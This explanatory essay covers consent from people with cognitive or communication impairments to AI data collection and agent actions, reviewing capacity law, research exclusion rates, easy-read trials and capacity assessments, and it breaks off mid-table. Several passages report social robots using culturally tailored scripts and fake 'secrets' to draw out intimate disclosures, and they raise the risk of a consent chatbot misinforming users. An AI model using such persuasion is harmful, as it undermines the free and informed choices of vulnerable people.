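# Consent from people with cognitive or communication impairments to AI data collection and agent actions

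## What consent does and how impairment affects it

Consent is agreement that makes an act permissible when it would otherwise wrong the person who agrees. Surgeons need it before they operate, researchers before they enrol someone in a study and, in many cases, companies before they record and reuse personal data. People are usually expected to read an explanation, think it over and answer. Many cannot do all of this without help, including people with intellectual disability (limits in reasoning and everyday skills that begin in childhood), dementia or brain injury, and people whom a stroke or a motor condition has left with little usable speech. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) want data from these people because speech recognisers and other systems work badly without it. Some of the same people use AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user, such as filling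 in forms, buying things or sharing information. They are therefore asked for consent in several settings, often in a form that suits them badly.

The philosopher Renée Jorgensen Bolinger, in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, uses the example of borrowing a mug to show how consent changes the morality of an act. A colleague who takes the mug without asking wrongs its owner, but if he has said she may borrow it, she does not wrong him, even though she picks it up in the same way. Other reasons, such as needing the mug to save a life, could also justify taking it, but without such a reason, whether she wrongs him depends on his permission. Heidi Hurd, in *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?*, a review of a book on consent in criminal law, notes that consent distinguishes a dinner party from a trespass and a football game from a battery.

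### The elements of valid consent

Agreement has this effect only when it is valid, which is usually taken to require information, understanding, voluntariness and an expressed choice. In the mug example, information is missing if the colleague doesn't tell the owner that she wants the mug for cleaning paintbrushes. Understanding is missing if she tells him in a language he barely speaks and he nods to be polite. His agreement is not voluntary if she is his manager and he says yes because he fears losing shifts. If he is out of the room, he has not expressed a choice, even if he would gladly have lent it. A choice can also be expressed without speech. For example, a patient who sees the needle and holds out an arm has, by convention, agreed to the blood test.

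Philosophers disagree about how much understanding consent requires. Some hold that the person must authorise the act autonomously, so a serious failure to understand invalidates the consent. Others think it is enough that the person asking was honest and gave a fair opportunity to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* illustrates the second view with a patient who could follow her doctor's simple explanation if she tried, but does not bother. It is hard to blame the doctor, but that depends on the patient's being able to understand. Someone with an intellectual disability may try hard and still not follow a standard form. The form then gives them no real opportunity to decide, so their consent looks doubtful on either view.

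A well-informed person may still not choose freely. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) collects cases involving social robots, which are machines that imitate human social signals. People helped one robot for nearly 30% longer when it used a script fitted to their cultural background. Another robot got people to share intimate information by first telling them "secrets" of its own. Berzuk and colleagues suspect that people may be unable to resist such cues even when they know how the robot works. They infer this from how automatic the reactions seem (infants already follow a robot's gaze), but it is still a reason not to treat disclosure as a complete safeguard for anyone, impaired or not.

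The standard for consent is also higher when the stakes are higher. A nurse does not need to give a long explanation before a routine blood test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the case for requiring consent procedures is stronger when the act is riskier or involves more private matters, and when the person asking has a greater conflict of interest and less supervision. A company that profits from the recordings it requests has such a conflict, even where the risk to any one speaker is small.

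### Thinking and communicating

A cognitive impairment makes it harder to take in, remember or weigh information. Intellectual disability, dementia and brain injury commonly involve cognitive impairment. A communication impairment makes it harder to understand or express messages. One kind is aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke. Another is dysarthria, which cerebral palsy and motor neurone disease can cause. People with dysarthria know the words they want to say but cannot control the muscles needed to say them.

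A person can have difficulty expressing a choice without having difficulty understanding it, or the reverse. A man with advanced motor neurone disease may understand every clause of a consent form but be able to answer only with his eyes, which a stranger will notice at once. (Some people with the disease also develop cognitive changes, so it isn't safe to assume that he understands.) A woman with the fluent type of aphasia may understand little of what others tell her, but she may talk at normal speed and with normal intonation, which hides her difficulty. People with dementia sometimes keep an easy conversational manner long after they have begun to have trouble following explanations.

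Researchers often fail to distinguish language impairment from speech or cognitive impairment. *Are People with Aphasia Included in Stroke Trials?* (Vaughan and Manning, 2023) reviewed 57 randomised trials and found that only seven described how researchers identified participants with aphasia. In one trial, the aphasia group may have included people who had dysarthria but no language problem. Some trials selected participants by their scores on the Mini-Mental State Examination or the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, short tests of memory and thinking that rely heavily on words. A person with aphasia can score poorly on these tests solely because of their language impairment.

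### Mental capacity and legal capacity

Mental capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. The same person may be able to decide about a haircut but not a mortgage, or in the morning but not in the evening. Legal capacity is the standing to hold rights and to have the law recognise one's decisions. A man who cannot understand what a company plans to do with his recordings lacks the mental capacity to decide whether to allow it. The law on legal capacity determines whether his signature binds him or whether someone else may sign instead.

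Many legal systems make legal capacity depend on mental capacity. In England and Wales, the test under the Mental Capacity Act 2005 is whether a person can understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate a decision (Harding, 2022, *Doing research with intellectually disabled participants*). Others must give all practicable support before concluding that the person cannot do this. Someone who understands everything but has no way to communicate a decision still fails the test.

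The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the UN disability convention, rejects any link between impairment and loss of legal capacity. Its *General comment No. 1* (2014) describes three grounds on which states take legal capacity away: a diagnosis, a decision that others expect to turn out badly, or a finding that the person's decision-making skills fall short. The Committee objects even to the third, because states apply such tests to disabled people in a discriminatory way and because the tests assume that the inner workings of a mind can be assessed accurately. The Committee reads the convention to mean that everyone keeps legal capacity and that the state owes people support in using it.

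### What needs permission, and what can go wrong

Questions of consent arise with AI in three settings, illustrated here by a woman with aphasia who lives alone. First, a developer asks to record her speech to train a recogniser. She gives permission to the developer, but the recordings may later be used for another purpose (secondary use). Second, her AI agent fills in a benefits form and shows her a permission prompt, a request for approval before it acts. If she approves, the agent acts in her name. She may receive such prompts many times a day while she is doing other things. Third, the agent accepts a pharmacy's terms for her and agrees that the pharmacy may keep her prescription history. This is delegated consent, which an agent gives to an outside party on its user's behalf. The pharmacy then relies on an agreement that she may never have seen.

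In each setting, people can wrong her by going ahead without her real agreement, by leaving her out because getting agreement seems like too much trouble, or by deciding for her when a clearer explanation or another half hour would have let her decide. Guarding against one of these wrongs can easily lead to another. An ethics committee worried about invalid consent can avoid it by keeping people like her out of studies. A relative who signs for her gets her into the study but takes the decision away from her.

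### How often research leaves people out

Formal exclusion is easy to count because studies publish their entry criteria. Bishop, Laugharne and colleagues (2023), in *The inclusion of adults with intellectual disabilities in health research*, took the first 200 consecutive studies that England's National Institute for Health and Care Research listed for 2019–2020, a sample their abstract wrongly calls random. They dropped 20 that concerned children or health staff and read the criteria of the other 180. They counted 140 studies (78%) that excluded adults with intellectual disability, 35 that included them and 5 that were unclear. They did not check who had actually enrolled.

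The team then wrote to the investigators of 170 of the studies and received 52 replies (30.6%). Over half of those who replied thought their study had at least some relevance to people with intellectual disability, and only 7.6% thought it had none. Of the respondents, 23.5% named resources as an obstacle and 27.4% considered their study unsuitable. One admitted that "accommodating people with intellectual disabilities did not come into our thinking". Because the response rate was low and only seven replies came from studies that included people with intellectual disabilities, the survey is more reliable on the kinds of reasons researchers have than on how common each one is. A panel of 25 people with intellectual disabilities discussed the replies without a researcher present. They concluded that most researchers lacked the motivation to include them, and they wanted researchers to ask people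 instead of assuming they would say no.

There are also serious reasons to protect people with impairments. Research aims to produce knowledge and only sometimes to benefit the participant. Even participants without impairments tend to overestimate what a trial will do for them. Bishop and colleagues note that some people with intellectual disability may also go along with whatever carers and professionals seem to want. Consent is poor protection for someone who cannot recognise a bad deal and is inclined to say yes. That may well justify excluding an individual who cannot make the decision from a risky study, but it does not justify excluding people whose ability to decide nobody has assessed.

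*How often do Australian government-funded interventional trials exclude adults with intellectual disability?* (Kargodorian, Christidis and colleagues, 2026) examined the registered eligibility criteria of 685 trials from 2022 to 2024, leaving out early-phase trials, where exclusion is easier to defend. Of these trials, 34.2% directly excluded people by diagnosis, cognitive capacity or capacity to consent, and 4.8% named intellectual disability. Capacity to consent was the most common ground, used in 119 trials, but only one trial specified how to assess it. A quarter of all trials had indirect exclusions, such as requiring participants to read and write English or leaving eligibility to the investigator's discretion. About 53% had neither kind of exclusion, though this does not prove that anyone with an intellectual disability took part.

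Australia looks far better than England on these numbers, but part of the gap is probably due to differences in how exclusion was counted. *Opening the door to university health research* (2022) summarises a review by Schwartz and colleagues, who judged that 74.6% of 248 trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health were likely to exclude adults with intellectual disability. Only 32.6% did so directly, which is close to the Australian figure. The higher figure also includes trials with practical barriers, such as literacy requirements. Bishop's team classified each study as a whole as "include" or "exclude", which may have caught more of these barriers than a search for particular wording would.

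People with communication impairments are also often left out of research. Vaughan and Manning chose stroke trials in which language ought to matter, such as trials of self-management and psychological support. At most 107 of the 7,313 participants (1.5%) had aphasia. Fourteen of the 57 trials excluded everyone with aphasia or communication problems, and another 18 were so unclear on this point that the true share of participants may be higher. In dementia research, people are often excluded before anyone asks them. Researchers have traditionally turned to carers or proxies, and relatives or care-home staff have decided that the person would not want to take part, according to *Principles and Strategies of Interviewing People with Advanced Dementia* (2025).

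The law can also restrict research with people who lack capacity. In England and Wales, Harding explains, a study may include them only if it concerns the condition that impairs them or its treatment, and only if it could not meet its aims without them. Research on how people with dementia use an ordinary shopping assistant might not qualify.

### What exclusion does to AI

*Improving the inclusion of an under-served group in trials* (2024) notes that when people who cannot consent are left out of medical trials, doctors often do not know which treatments are safe and work best for them. The figures above show how institutions behave when consent looks difficult, but they do not measure the gaps in AI data, because clinical trials do not supply the recordings that train speech recognisers. The evidence from AI development is more limited but suggests similar behaviour. Bonnielin Swenor, writing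 in *Disability data futures* (2024), cites a review of nationally representative US federal surveys that found none with a protocol for making data collection accessible to disabled people.

People can also be excluded after their data is collected. A data scientist interviewed for *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* (2025) described recordings of speech that the team could not understand. A co-worker said the speech most likely came from users with speech disabilities. Nobody could confirm this or had a plan for such data, so the team left the recordings out of the analysis. This is a single anecdote, but if the co-worker was right, those users gave up their data without benefiting from it.

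The resulting systems work worst for the people missing from the data. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) reports that commercial recognisers get fewer than 5% of words wrong on typical speech, while dysarthria frequently makes a voice interface useless. Cognitive impairment seems to reduce accuracy less. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) cites a study in which word error rates were 15% to 34% for cognitively normal older adults and 23% to 34% for those with memory complaints, mild cognitive impairment or dementia. *SocialMirror* (2026) attributes similar failures in recognising speech and behaviour to training data that come largely from people without such conditions.

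Training on more impaired speech helps recognisers, although such speech is surely also harder to recognise whatever the training data. In *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026) trained a public recogniser further on impaired speech. Their best entry got 7.81% of characters wrong on a hidden test set, compared with 15.26% for the official baseline. Among speakers new to the system, the extra training cut errors most for those whose speech an off-the-shelf recogniser transcribes least accurately. Errors may be more frequent in everyday talk, which consists mostly of new sentences, because the system got 6.42% of characters wrong on new sentences and only 2.58% on sentences from its training data.

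These errors affect consent when someone uses a voice-controlled agent, because the recogniser that gets her shopping list wrong also has to detect her "no" to a permission prompt. Reducing them takes more recordings from people like her, but *Contributing to Accessibility Datasets* (2023), a case study with blind participants, warns that others can use such datasets to identify contributors or infer a disability, correctly or not, without their consent.

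## Explaining data use in a form the person can understand

A developer who asks a woman with an intellectual disability for recordings of her voice has to tell her what will happen to them. A standard consent form does not do this if she cannot follow it. The usual remedy is easy-read information, which is written for people with intellectual disabilities in short sentences and common words, usually with pictures. Public services in many countries now use it. *Easy Read Health Information for People With Intellectual Disabilities* (Wilson, Irvine and colleagues, 2026), a review of 29 studies, traces the rise of easy-read to self-advocacy groups in the late twentieth century. The review found that people with intellectual disabilities value easy-read, but it found little good evidence that they learn more from it.

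### How people make easy-read material

The writer of a consent sheet first decides what the person needs to know in order to choose. For voice recordings, this might be what the company will record and why, who else will get the recordings, how long they will be kept, what could go wrong, and that the person can refuse. Suppose the standard form allows the company to "retain and process recordings to develop and improve speech technologies, including through third parties". An easy-read version might say, "We will keep the recordings of your voice. We will use them to teach computers to understand speech. Other companies may use them too." This is much easier to read, but it doesn't ask for quite the same permission. "Speech technologies" could include a computer that talks in the person's voice, and they might object to that but be happy to help with the rest. The writer has to judge which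 details could change someone's mind and keep those, even if the sheet gets longer.

Guidelines such as *Am I Making Myself Clear*, from the British intellectual disability charity Mencap, advise on plain English, layout and pictures, but there is no agreed standard. Wilson and colleagues counted 20 different guidance documents across their 29 studies, and nine of the 21 publications that described how a resource was made mentioned no guidance.

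Some common advice on simplifying text may be wrong. Buell (2019), in *An open randomised controlled trial of the effects of linguistic simplification*, notes that the UK Department of Health recommended repeating words rather than varying them, although one study had linked repeated nouns and verbs to worse comprehension. In another study, familiar connecting words such as "because" and "so" helped readers draw conclusions, while more common vocabulary made no significant difference. Splitting "We remove your name so nobody knows it is you" into two short sentences without "so" may therefore make it harder to understand. *Opening the door to university health research*, written by self-advocates, parents and researchers, suggests using a glossary to explain difficult words that have to stay. Its companion sheet explains what consent is.

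The intended readers should then review drafts. In the studies that Wilson and colleagues reviewed, up to 21 people commented on up to six drafts, but only 13 studies included people with intellectual disability among the writers or reviewers, and only three involved them from start to finish. Existing easy-read health material is often too hard to read, with an average reading age of 13 to 14 in two analyses from the review, while other research suggests aiming for 8.

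Finally, someone can go through the sheet with the reader. A supporter (someone who helps a person decide but has no power to decide for them) may define a word, point to a picture, give an example or ask what the reader thinks. People with intellectual disability often value this help more than the sheet. However, Chinn and Homeyard (2016), in *Easy read and accessible information for people with intellectual disabilities*, describe supporters whose own views influenced how they presented information about cancer or healthy living. Some promoted approved behaviour instead of setting out choices, and some avoided the parts they found upsetting. Similarly, a care worker who likes the idea of a speech project could easily hurry past the page about other companies. Some people also want to deal with private information by themselves, according to guidance from the University of Bristol.

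### Trials with people with intellectual disability

Chinn and Homeyard reviewed 42 papers on adapted written information. Most described how clinicians had made a resource or what readers thought of it. Seven studies compared how well people understood adapted and unadapted versions, and only one found that people understood the adapted version better. One of the other six was about consent to research. The experiments were small, with 13 to 85 participants, and left out people with little or no spoken language. People who already read well tended to do better, and adapting the text did not usually help those who struggled.

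The evidence on whether picture symbols help people understand text is mixed. Jones and colleagues (2007), in *Symbols can improve the reading comprehension of adults with learning disabilities*, gave 19 adults with mild or borderline disabilities four short passages, and the adults scored significantly higher on the two with symbols. This appears to be the only positive result in Chinn and Homeyard's review. Poncelas and Murphy (2007), in *Accessible Information for People with Intellectual Disabilities*, randomly gave people a simplified election manifesto with or without symbols and let them keep it while they answered questions. Both groups understood rather little, and the symbols made no difference overall, though within the symbols group, people who had seen such symbols before did better when questioned a second time. In *Symbolated texts as an assistive technology* (2025), people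 with intellectual and developmental disabilities understood significantly less and read more slowly when symbols accompanied the text.

One plausible explanation is that people also have to learn what a symbol means. A padlock means "private" only to someone who knows the convention, and no obvious picture represents training a model on speech. These results are about symbols, so they do not show that a photograph of the person who will make the recording would be useless.

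Buell's trial tested wording and explanation together. Sixty adults with intellectual disability read a text of about 280 words on food and health. It was written either at US grade 4, for ages eight to nine, or at grade 14, university level, which matched the hardest texts the Department of Health had published as easy-read. Buell randomly assigned each person to one version, with or without a scripted explanation. In the explanation, the researcher summarised the topic, clarified each page, gave an example question and drew a conclusion from the text.

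Neither the simpler wording nor the explanation made a significant difference to scores. When Buell adjusted for vocabulary, people given the simple text with an explanation did better than those given the difficult text with an explanation, but this was a follow-up comparison and needs repeating. Vocabulary alone accounted for 47% of the variation in scores.

The trial was too small to rule out a benefit from simplifying the text. Buell chose the sample size to detect a large effect, and the results are consistent with a difference of about four points out of 28 between the two texts. Even the simple text was probably too hard for many participants, whose average reading comprehension was that of a seven-year-old. Buell also excluded 12 people who could not read at beginner level, so the trial did not test those who most need the information in another form.

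Later studies have not changed this conclusion much. None of the 29 studies in Wilson and colleagues' review showed a statistically significant gain in knowledge due to the easy-read material itself. In one randomised study, knowledge improved and stayed better for six months, but supporters were present during and after the sessions, so it is impossible to tell how much the easy-read material contributed.

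A disability-rights advocate could fairly reply that nobody demands such proof for the forms everyone else gets. People with intellectual disability have a right to information written for them, and in several studies they reported more confidence and took a larger part in their care when they received it. Someone more concerned with protection would worry that a friendly sheet with pictures can make an agreement look informed when it isn't. Both points seem right. Developers should provide easy-read material, but they still need to check whether the person understood it.

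### Trials of shorter consent forms

Two much larger trials tested shorter forms on people not selected for any impairment. *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms* (Grady, Touloumi and colleagues, 2017) reports a study within START, a trial of when to begin HIV treatment. The researchers randomly assigned 154 clinics in 21 countries to use either a standard form, with a template of 5,927 words, or a concise one of 1,821 words. Among the 4,229 people analysed, 80.2% of those with the concise form and 82.0% of those with the standard form knew that chance would decide when they started treatment. Both groups had a median score of 13 out of 16 on the full set of questions. Removing more than two thirds of the words therefore did not measurably improve or reduce understanding.

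Other differences were larger. Only 73.4% of participants in the lowest education group answered the question about chance correctly, compared with 93.3% of those with postgraduate education. At clinics that always posted the form before the visit, 86.0% got it right, compared with 77.9% at other clinics. The researchers did not randomise which clinics posted forms, so better organisation at the clinics that posted them may explain some of this gap. Still, sending a form early costs very little and gives someone who reads slowly a chance to go through it with a supporter.

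Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) got a better result in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*. They asked 334 healthy US adults to imagine joining a stroke-prevention trial and randomly gave them one of three forms online. The long form was the 21-page original from a drug company's trial, the medium form had 14 pages and the short form had three. The medium and short forms used simpler words, shorter sentences, tables and timelines, which lowered the reading level from about grade 11 to below grade 6. Participants then answered 14 questions without being able to look back at the form. Those with the medium form got 79.3% right, compared with 69.3% for the short form and 65.7% for the long one. The medium form also helped more people identify the drug's most common risk (68.2%, compared with 31.1% for the long form).

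The difference between the trials may be due to how the researchers rewrote the forms. Grady and colleagues cut the length drastically but lowered the reading level only from grade 10.3 to 9.2, partly because sponsors and ethics committees were wary of changes. Staff at their clinics also explained the study in person, which may have evened out differences between the forms. Emanuel and colleagues' short form did worse than their medium one even though it was slightly easier to read. People seem to need a certain amount of detail, and three pages seem to have been too few for this trial.

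At least 93% of Emanuel and colleagues' participants felt well informed whichever form they read, even though those who read the long form got a third of the questions wrong. A developer who asks "Do you feel you have been told enough?" will therefore learn very little about what someone has understood.

Neither trial reported results for people with cognitive or communication impairments, so applying the findings to them would be risky. Emanuel and colleagues found that the medium form did not improve comprehension among less educated participants, though it did no harm. Fourteen pages written for an eleven-year-old would still be far too difficult for most of the people in Buell's trial.

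### What an Australian easy-read sheet kept and left out

In May 2026 the University of New South Wales (UNSW) prepared two information sheets for a project to design an AI tool that would help people with intellectual disability and their carers notice worsening health. The *Administered Questionnaire Participant Information Statement* (2026) is an easy-read sheet for people with intellectual disability, and the *Online Participant Information Statement* (2026) is a standard sheet for families, advocates and service providers. The easy-read sheet is not a direct translation of the standard one, and some differences may reflect their different readers. Both sheets are for consent to a survey of about 15 minutes, and neither includes a request for health records to train the tool.

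| Topic | Standard sheet | Easy-read sheet |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | A generative AI tool for noticing signs of deteriorating physical or mental health | "A new computer tool (AI)" for noticing when health is getting worse |
| Survey questions | Care plans, use of technology, acceptance of AI and several other topics | "Your experiences" and "Your ideas" |
| Storage | At least 7 years, in a form that does not identify the person | 7 years, with no name |
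| Future research | Extensions of the project, closely related work or the same general area | "May be used in future research" |
| Withdrawal | Possible until the person submits the answers, which are anonymous | The same, because "we do not know which one is yours" |
| Privacy rights | Rights to see and correct personal information under state law | Not mentioned, though there are contact details for complaints |

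UNSW's easy-read sheet keeps most of what someone needs for a short survey. It clearly states that people can say no and that nothing bad will happen if they do. It also warns them plainly that some questions might upset them, and it explains withdrawal rather well. Buell, Pounds and colleagues (2024), in *Easy read health information for people with intellectual disabilities*, compared five pairs of texts and found that the easy-read versions often used language that was less empowering and inclusive. The UNSW sheet avoids this in at least one place by telling readers that their ideas are important.

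The treatment of future research is worse. The standard sheet limits it to related work, but the easy-read sheet has no limit, so people with intellectual disability appear to give a broader permission than their carers do. UNSW could have kept the limit in one short sentence: "We may use your answers in other studies like this one." The easy-read sheet does offer more choice, because it has an optional box for future use, whereas the standard sheet includes this permission in the general agreement. But the easy-read sheet also lists possible future use among the things that will happen to every participant's information, so a reader who leaves the box empty cannot tell which statement applies.

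The only explanation of AI is the phrase "computer tool". The standard sheet uses more technical language but also doesn't explain how the tool works or that it could be wrong. This is probably enough for a survey about people's experiences and ideas, but it would not be enough if UNSW later asked the same people to let the tool analyse their health.

### What is hard to simplify about AI

Some facts about AI, such as what the data will be used for later, are hard to put in easy-read because they are hard to state at all. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, give the example of a voice actor who lets a company use recordings for audiobook narration. The resulting model could also imitate the actor making political endorsements or delivering hate speech, and nobody can list everything else it might produce.

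Data use is also hard to explain because companies can work out things that people never told them. Pistilli and Trevelin recall how the US retailer Target used an algorithm to identify pregnant customers from purchases such as vitamins and unscented products. A father found out that his teenage daughter was pregnant after the company sent her advertisements for baby products. Someone who agrees to share "recordings of your voice" may likewise not know that a company could use them to look for signs of a stroke or worsening dementia. An easy-read sheet should therefore explain what the company may try to find out as well as what it collects, for example, "We may use your voice to guess if you are ill."

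Training is also hard to undo. A model learns by adjusting many internal values, and deleting a recording does not reverse those adjustments. Developers can retrain the model without the recording, but this is expensive, and methods for removing the influence of particular data are still difficult to use on large models. A simple explanation would be: "We can delete your recording. The computer may still keep what it learned from it." Many readers would need an example to understand this, but a bad example could mislead them. For instance, comparing it to taking an egg out of a cake would suggest that removal is always impossible.

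### Whether anyone can be informed about AI training

Pistilli and Trevelin conclude that people cannot meaningfully consent to the many outputs that their data might make possible. They argue that consent normally has a specific purpose, reasonably predictable results and a way to withdraw, and that generative AI undermines all three. Even developers cannot predict exactly what their models will produce. If Pistilli and Trevelin are right, the problem extends beyond people with impairments, and easy-read documents will not solve it.

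The argument is strongest against requests with no real limits. If a company wants recordings "to improve our products and services", or plans to publish them for anyone to use, it can only honestly tell people that it doesn't know what will follow. Some might knowingly accept that, as someone might give away old letters without caring who reads them. But Pistilli and Trevelin point out that harms to privacy are often small, spread out and slow to appear, so people have trouble weighing them when they sign. From a data-governance point of view, this is a good reason for the law to restrict some uses even when people have agreed to them.

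However, if informed consent required foreseeing every result, surgical patients could not give it either. They know what the surgeon intends to do, what the main risks are, and that something unexpected could go wrong. The voice actor could know as much about the audiobooks. If the company then makes the voice endorse a politician, it has gone beyond what the actor allowed, but this does not make the original agreement uninformed. An enforceable limit on how the company could use the voice would have helped the actor more than a longer explanation.

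Limits on how data will be used are easy to explain. Many people who could not follow a description of machine learning could understand "We will only use your voice to help computers understand speech. We will not make a computer talk like you." A developer can therefore make consent better informed by promising to do less with the data, provided that it can keep the promise.

An ethics committee that accepts other speakers who can't explain how a model learns should not turn away a woman with an intellectual disability because she can't explain it either. But she may be at greater risk from changes nobody can foresee. Another contributor might read in the news that the company has changed its plans and write to object. If she relies on others to read to her, she may never hear of the change unless the company tells her in a form she can use.

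### Language models that write or explain consent material

Language models can draft simple text in seconds, but a good plain-language draft may still be too hard for people with cognitive or reading disabilities. Plain language is for the general public, while easy language, or easy-read, is a simpler form for these readers. *SimplifyMyText* (2025) describes an online system that uses language models to turn documents into plain language for various audiences. *CardiffNLP at CLEARS-2025* (2025) describes an entry in a contest for rewriting Spanish texts in both plain language and easy-read. Khallaf, Eugeni and Sharoff (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, used pairs of standard and easy-read English texts to train four models to predict what kind of simplification a sentence needs.

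A correct prediction of this kind does not show that a person with intellectual disability would understand the new sentence. Neither does its reading level, a popular measure of success because software can calculate it. *Trial Evaluation* reports a randomised trial in which 211 providers of health information edited texts with or without an automated plain-language tool. Texts edited with the tool were suitable for readers with significantly fewer years of schooling. This is useful for editors, but in Buell's trial a difference of ten school grades between two texts had no significant effect on what people with intellectual disability understood.

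Reading levels also do not show whether a simplified text has left something out. If a model deleted the limit on future research from UNSW's standard sheet, the permission would become broader and the reading-level score would improve. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025) uses a better kind of test, with multiple-choice questions written from the original texts by researchers who had not looked at the simplified versions and so could not favour what the model had kept. For consent material, the questions should cover the facts that might change someone's decision, and people with intellectual disability should answer them. Until a draft has passed such a test, someone who knows the project needs to compare it with the original line by line.

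A chatbot could also answer questions about a consent form. It can repeat an explanation many times without getting impatient, and it would suit people who don't want a relative or care worker to know what they are asking about. But Emanuel and colleagues note that there is no strong evidence that digital consent tools in general improve understanding. In Buell's trial, participants were mostly passive during the explanation and seldom asked anything, even with a researcher sitting beside them. A chatbot that waits for questions would probably do little for them, so it would have to raise the important points itself, one at a time, and invite a response to each.

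A chatbot's mistakes are more serious here than in ordinary conversation. If a woman asks whether the company will share her voice, the chatbot wrongly says no, and she then agrees, her consent is based on false information from the company's own system. Developers could reduce this risk by restricting the chatbot to human-approved answers and passing other questions to a named staff member. They would also have to make sure it does not use persuasive tactics like those of the social robots Berzuk and colleagues describe.

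## Deciding whether a person can decide, alone or with support

Anyone seeking valid consent has to find out whether the person can make this particular decision and what help would make a difference. A man may be unable to decide even after a clear explanation of what a company will do with recordings of his voice, while another may manage with a poor explanation because his sister goes through it with him. Researchers and clinicians usually investigate this by assessing mental capacity. Many disability-rights advocates think these assessments do more harm than good and would put the effort into support instead.

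### Four abilities and the English test

The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso broke the capacity to decide into four abilities. For consent to research, *Decision-making capacity for research participation among addicted people* defines them as understanding the relevant information, appreciating how taking part would affect one's own situation, reasoning with the information, and expressing a choice. The same abilities would matter if a company asked a man with early dementia whether it could keep recordings of his voice to train its software.

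He understands the request if he grasps that the company will store his voice, a computer will learn from it, other companies may get it, and he can refuse. Appreciation means seeing that these facts apply to him. He might explain them correctly and still believe that the company will delete his own recordings because the woman who asked was kind, or that training the software is a treatment for his speech. Alzheimer's disease often reduces people's awareness of their own condition. According to *Assessing capacity to consent for research in cognitively impaired older patients* (2017), a review of assessment tools, patients may then reason better about someone else's situation than about their own.

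Reasoning means weighing yes against no based on what the person cares about. "I'd like to help people who talk like me, and I don't mind who listens" is enough, and so is "I don't trust computers." The person doesn't have to reach the same conclusion as the assessor.

A person expresses a choice if they give an answer and stick to it long enough for someone to act on it. This is usually the easiest part of giving consent. In *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease*, 76 people with Alzheimer's answered questions about a medical treatment. On average, they scored 1.8 out of 2 for expressing a choice but only 0.7 for understanding benefits and risks. *Supporting informed clinical trial decisions* (McCormack, Wylie and colleagues, 2019) cites a study in which every participant with an intellectual disability could express a choice about taking part in research,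 but only 6% met all of the investigators' requirements for informed consent. A clear yes is therefore weak evidence that someone has understood the question.

England's Mental Capacity Act tests much the same abilities, with some differences that matter for data. It doesn't list appreciation separately, so assessors usually consider it as part of understanding or weighing. It does list retaining information, but the man only has to remember it for long enough to decide. His consent still counts if he forgets the conversation later that day. But he can hardly withdraw a permission he doesn't remember giving, so a company that plans to keep recordings of his voice for ten years ought to remind him from time to time.

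The information he has to understand includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of saying yes, saying no or not deciding. For voice recordings, these probably include strangers listening to them and the software keeping what it learned from the recordings after the company deletes them. He does not have to understand how a neural network adjusts its internal values.

The Act also requires the assessor to presume that the man can decide until the evidence shows otherwise, and an unwise choice is not enough to show it. He lacks capacity only if his difficulty comes from an impairment of the mind or brain. If he can't follow because the company's form is badly written, or can't refuse because his son is intimidating him, he doesn't lack capacity under the Act, though his consent may be invalid for other reasons. *Capacity, the 'support principle' and assisted dying* (2026), a post on the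 legal blog Mental Capacity Law and Policy, points out that the Act's rule about giving support first requires professionals to help him become able to decide.

### Checking what someone has understood

The simplest check is to ask the person to explain in their own words what they are agreeing to. "What will we do with your recordings?" works better than "Do you understand?", because many people will say yes to the latter out of politeness. If the person leaves out that other companies may hear the recordings, the explainer goes over it again in a different way and asks once more. The person might also repeat "it's to train the computer" without knowing what it means, so it helps to ask about a concrete case, such as "Could someone at another company hear you?" People who speak little need a way to answer by pointing or choosing between pictures, or the check will measure their speech instead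 of their understanding.

The same idea can work on a website. W3C's *Cognitive Accessibility Research Modules* (2026), an early draft from the organisation that sets web standards, suggests asking users to show that they understand the terms, because ticking a yes-or-no box doesn't do that. One of its sample questions is "Can I leave at any time?"

The University of California, San Diego Brief Assessment of Capacity to Consent (UBACC) is a scored version of this kind of check. A researcher explains the study, asks ten questions and scores each answer 0 if it clearly shows inability, 2 if it is clearly adequate and 1 if it falls in between. *Patient reported measures of informed consent for clinical trials* classes four of the questions as understanding, five as appreciation and one as reasoning. No question tests whether the person can express a choice. *A new brief instrument for assessing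 decisional capacity for clinical research* (2007) describes how researchers developed the UBACC with 127 outpatients who had schizophrenia or a related disorder and 30 healthy people, who all heard about a simulated drug trial. The assessment usually took less than five minutes. Its developers meant it to identify people who needed a fuller assessment or a better explanation.

Researchers often use it to decide who may sign. Scores are whole numbers, so the usual cut-off of 14.5 out of 20 means at least 15. *Promoting successful participation of people living with Alzheimer's disease and related dementias* gives this cut-off a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 100%. It would therefore pass 89% of people who have capacity and nobody who lacks it, which seems too good to hold for every group and every study. In *Contact heat sensitivity and reports of unpleasantness in communicative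 people*, participants above the cut-off signed for themselves, while the others gave assent and a legal surrogate consented. Under the protocol for *SUCCEED Africa*, a study of people with psychosis, a score of 11 or below is treated as a sign of incapacity, and researchers use their own judgement from 12 upwards. Someone who scored 13 could not have signed in the contact heat study but might be able to in SUCCEED Africa.

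Xu, Fields and colleagues (2023), in *Application of a Decisional Capacity Assessment for Older Research Participants*, gave the UBACC by telephone to 130 older adults with cognitive impairment. They changed one question to suit their study, which offered social contact over the phone. The table shows six of the UBACC's topics, with questions a company could ask about voice recordings.

| Topic | Correct answers, Xu and colleagues | Matching question about voice recordings |
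|---|---|---|
| Taking part is voluntary | 96.2% | Do you have to let us record you? |
| Leaving does not affect other services | 94.6% | If you stop, can you still use our app? |
| Purpose | 89.2% | Why do we want your voice? |
| Tasks | 72.3% | What will we ask you to do? |
| Risks and discomforts | 53.1% | What might you not like about this? |
| There may be no benefit | 12.3% | Could this turn out to do nothing for you? |

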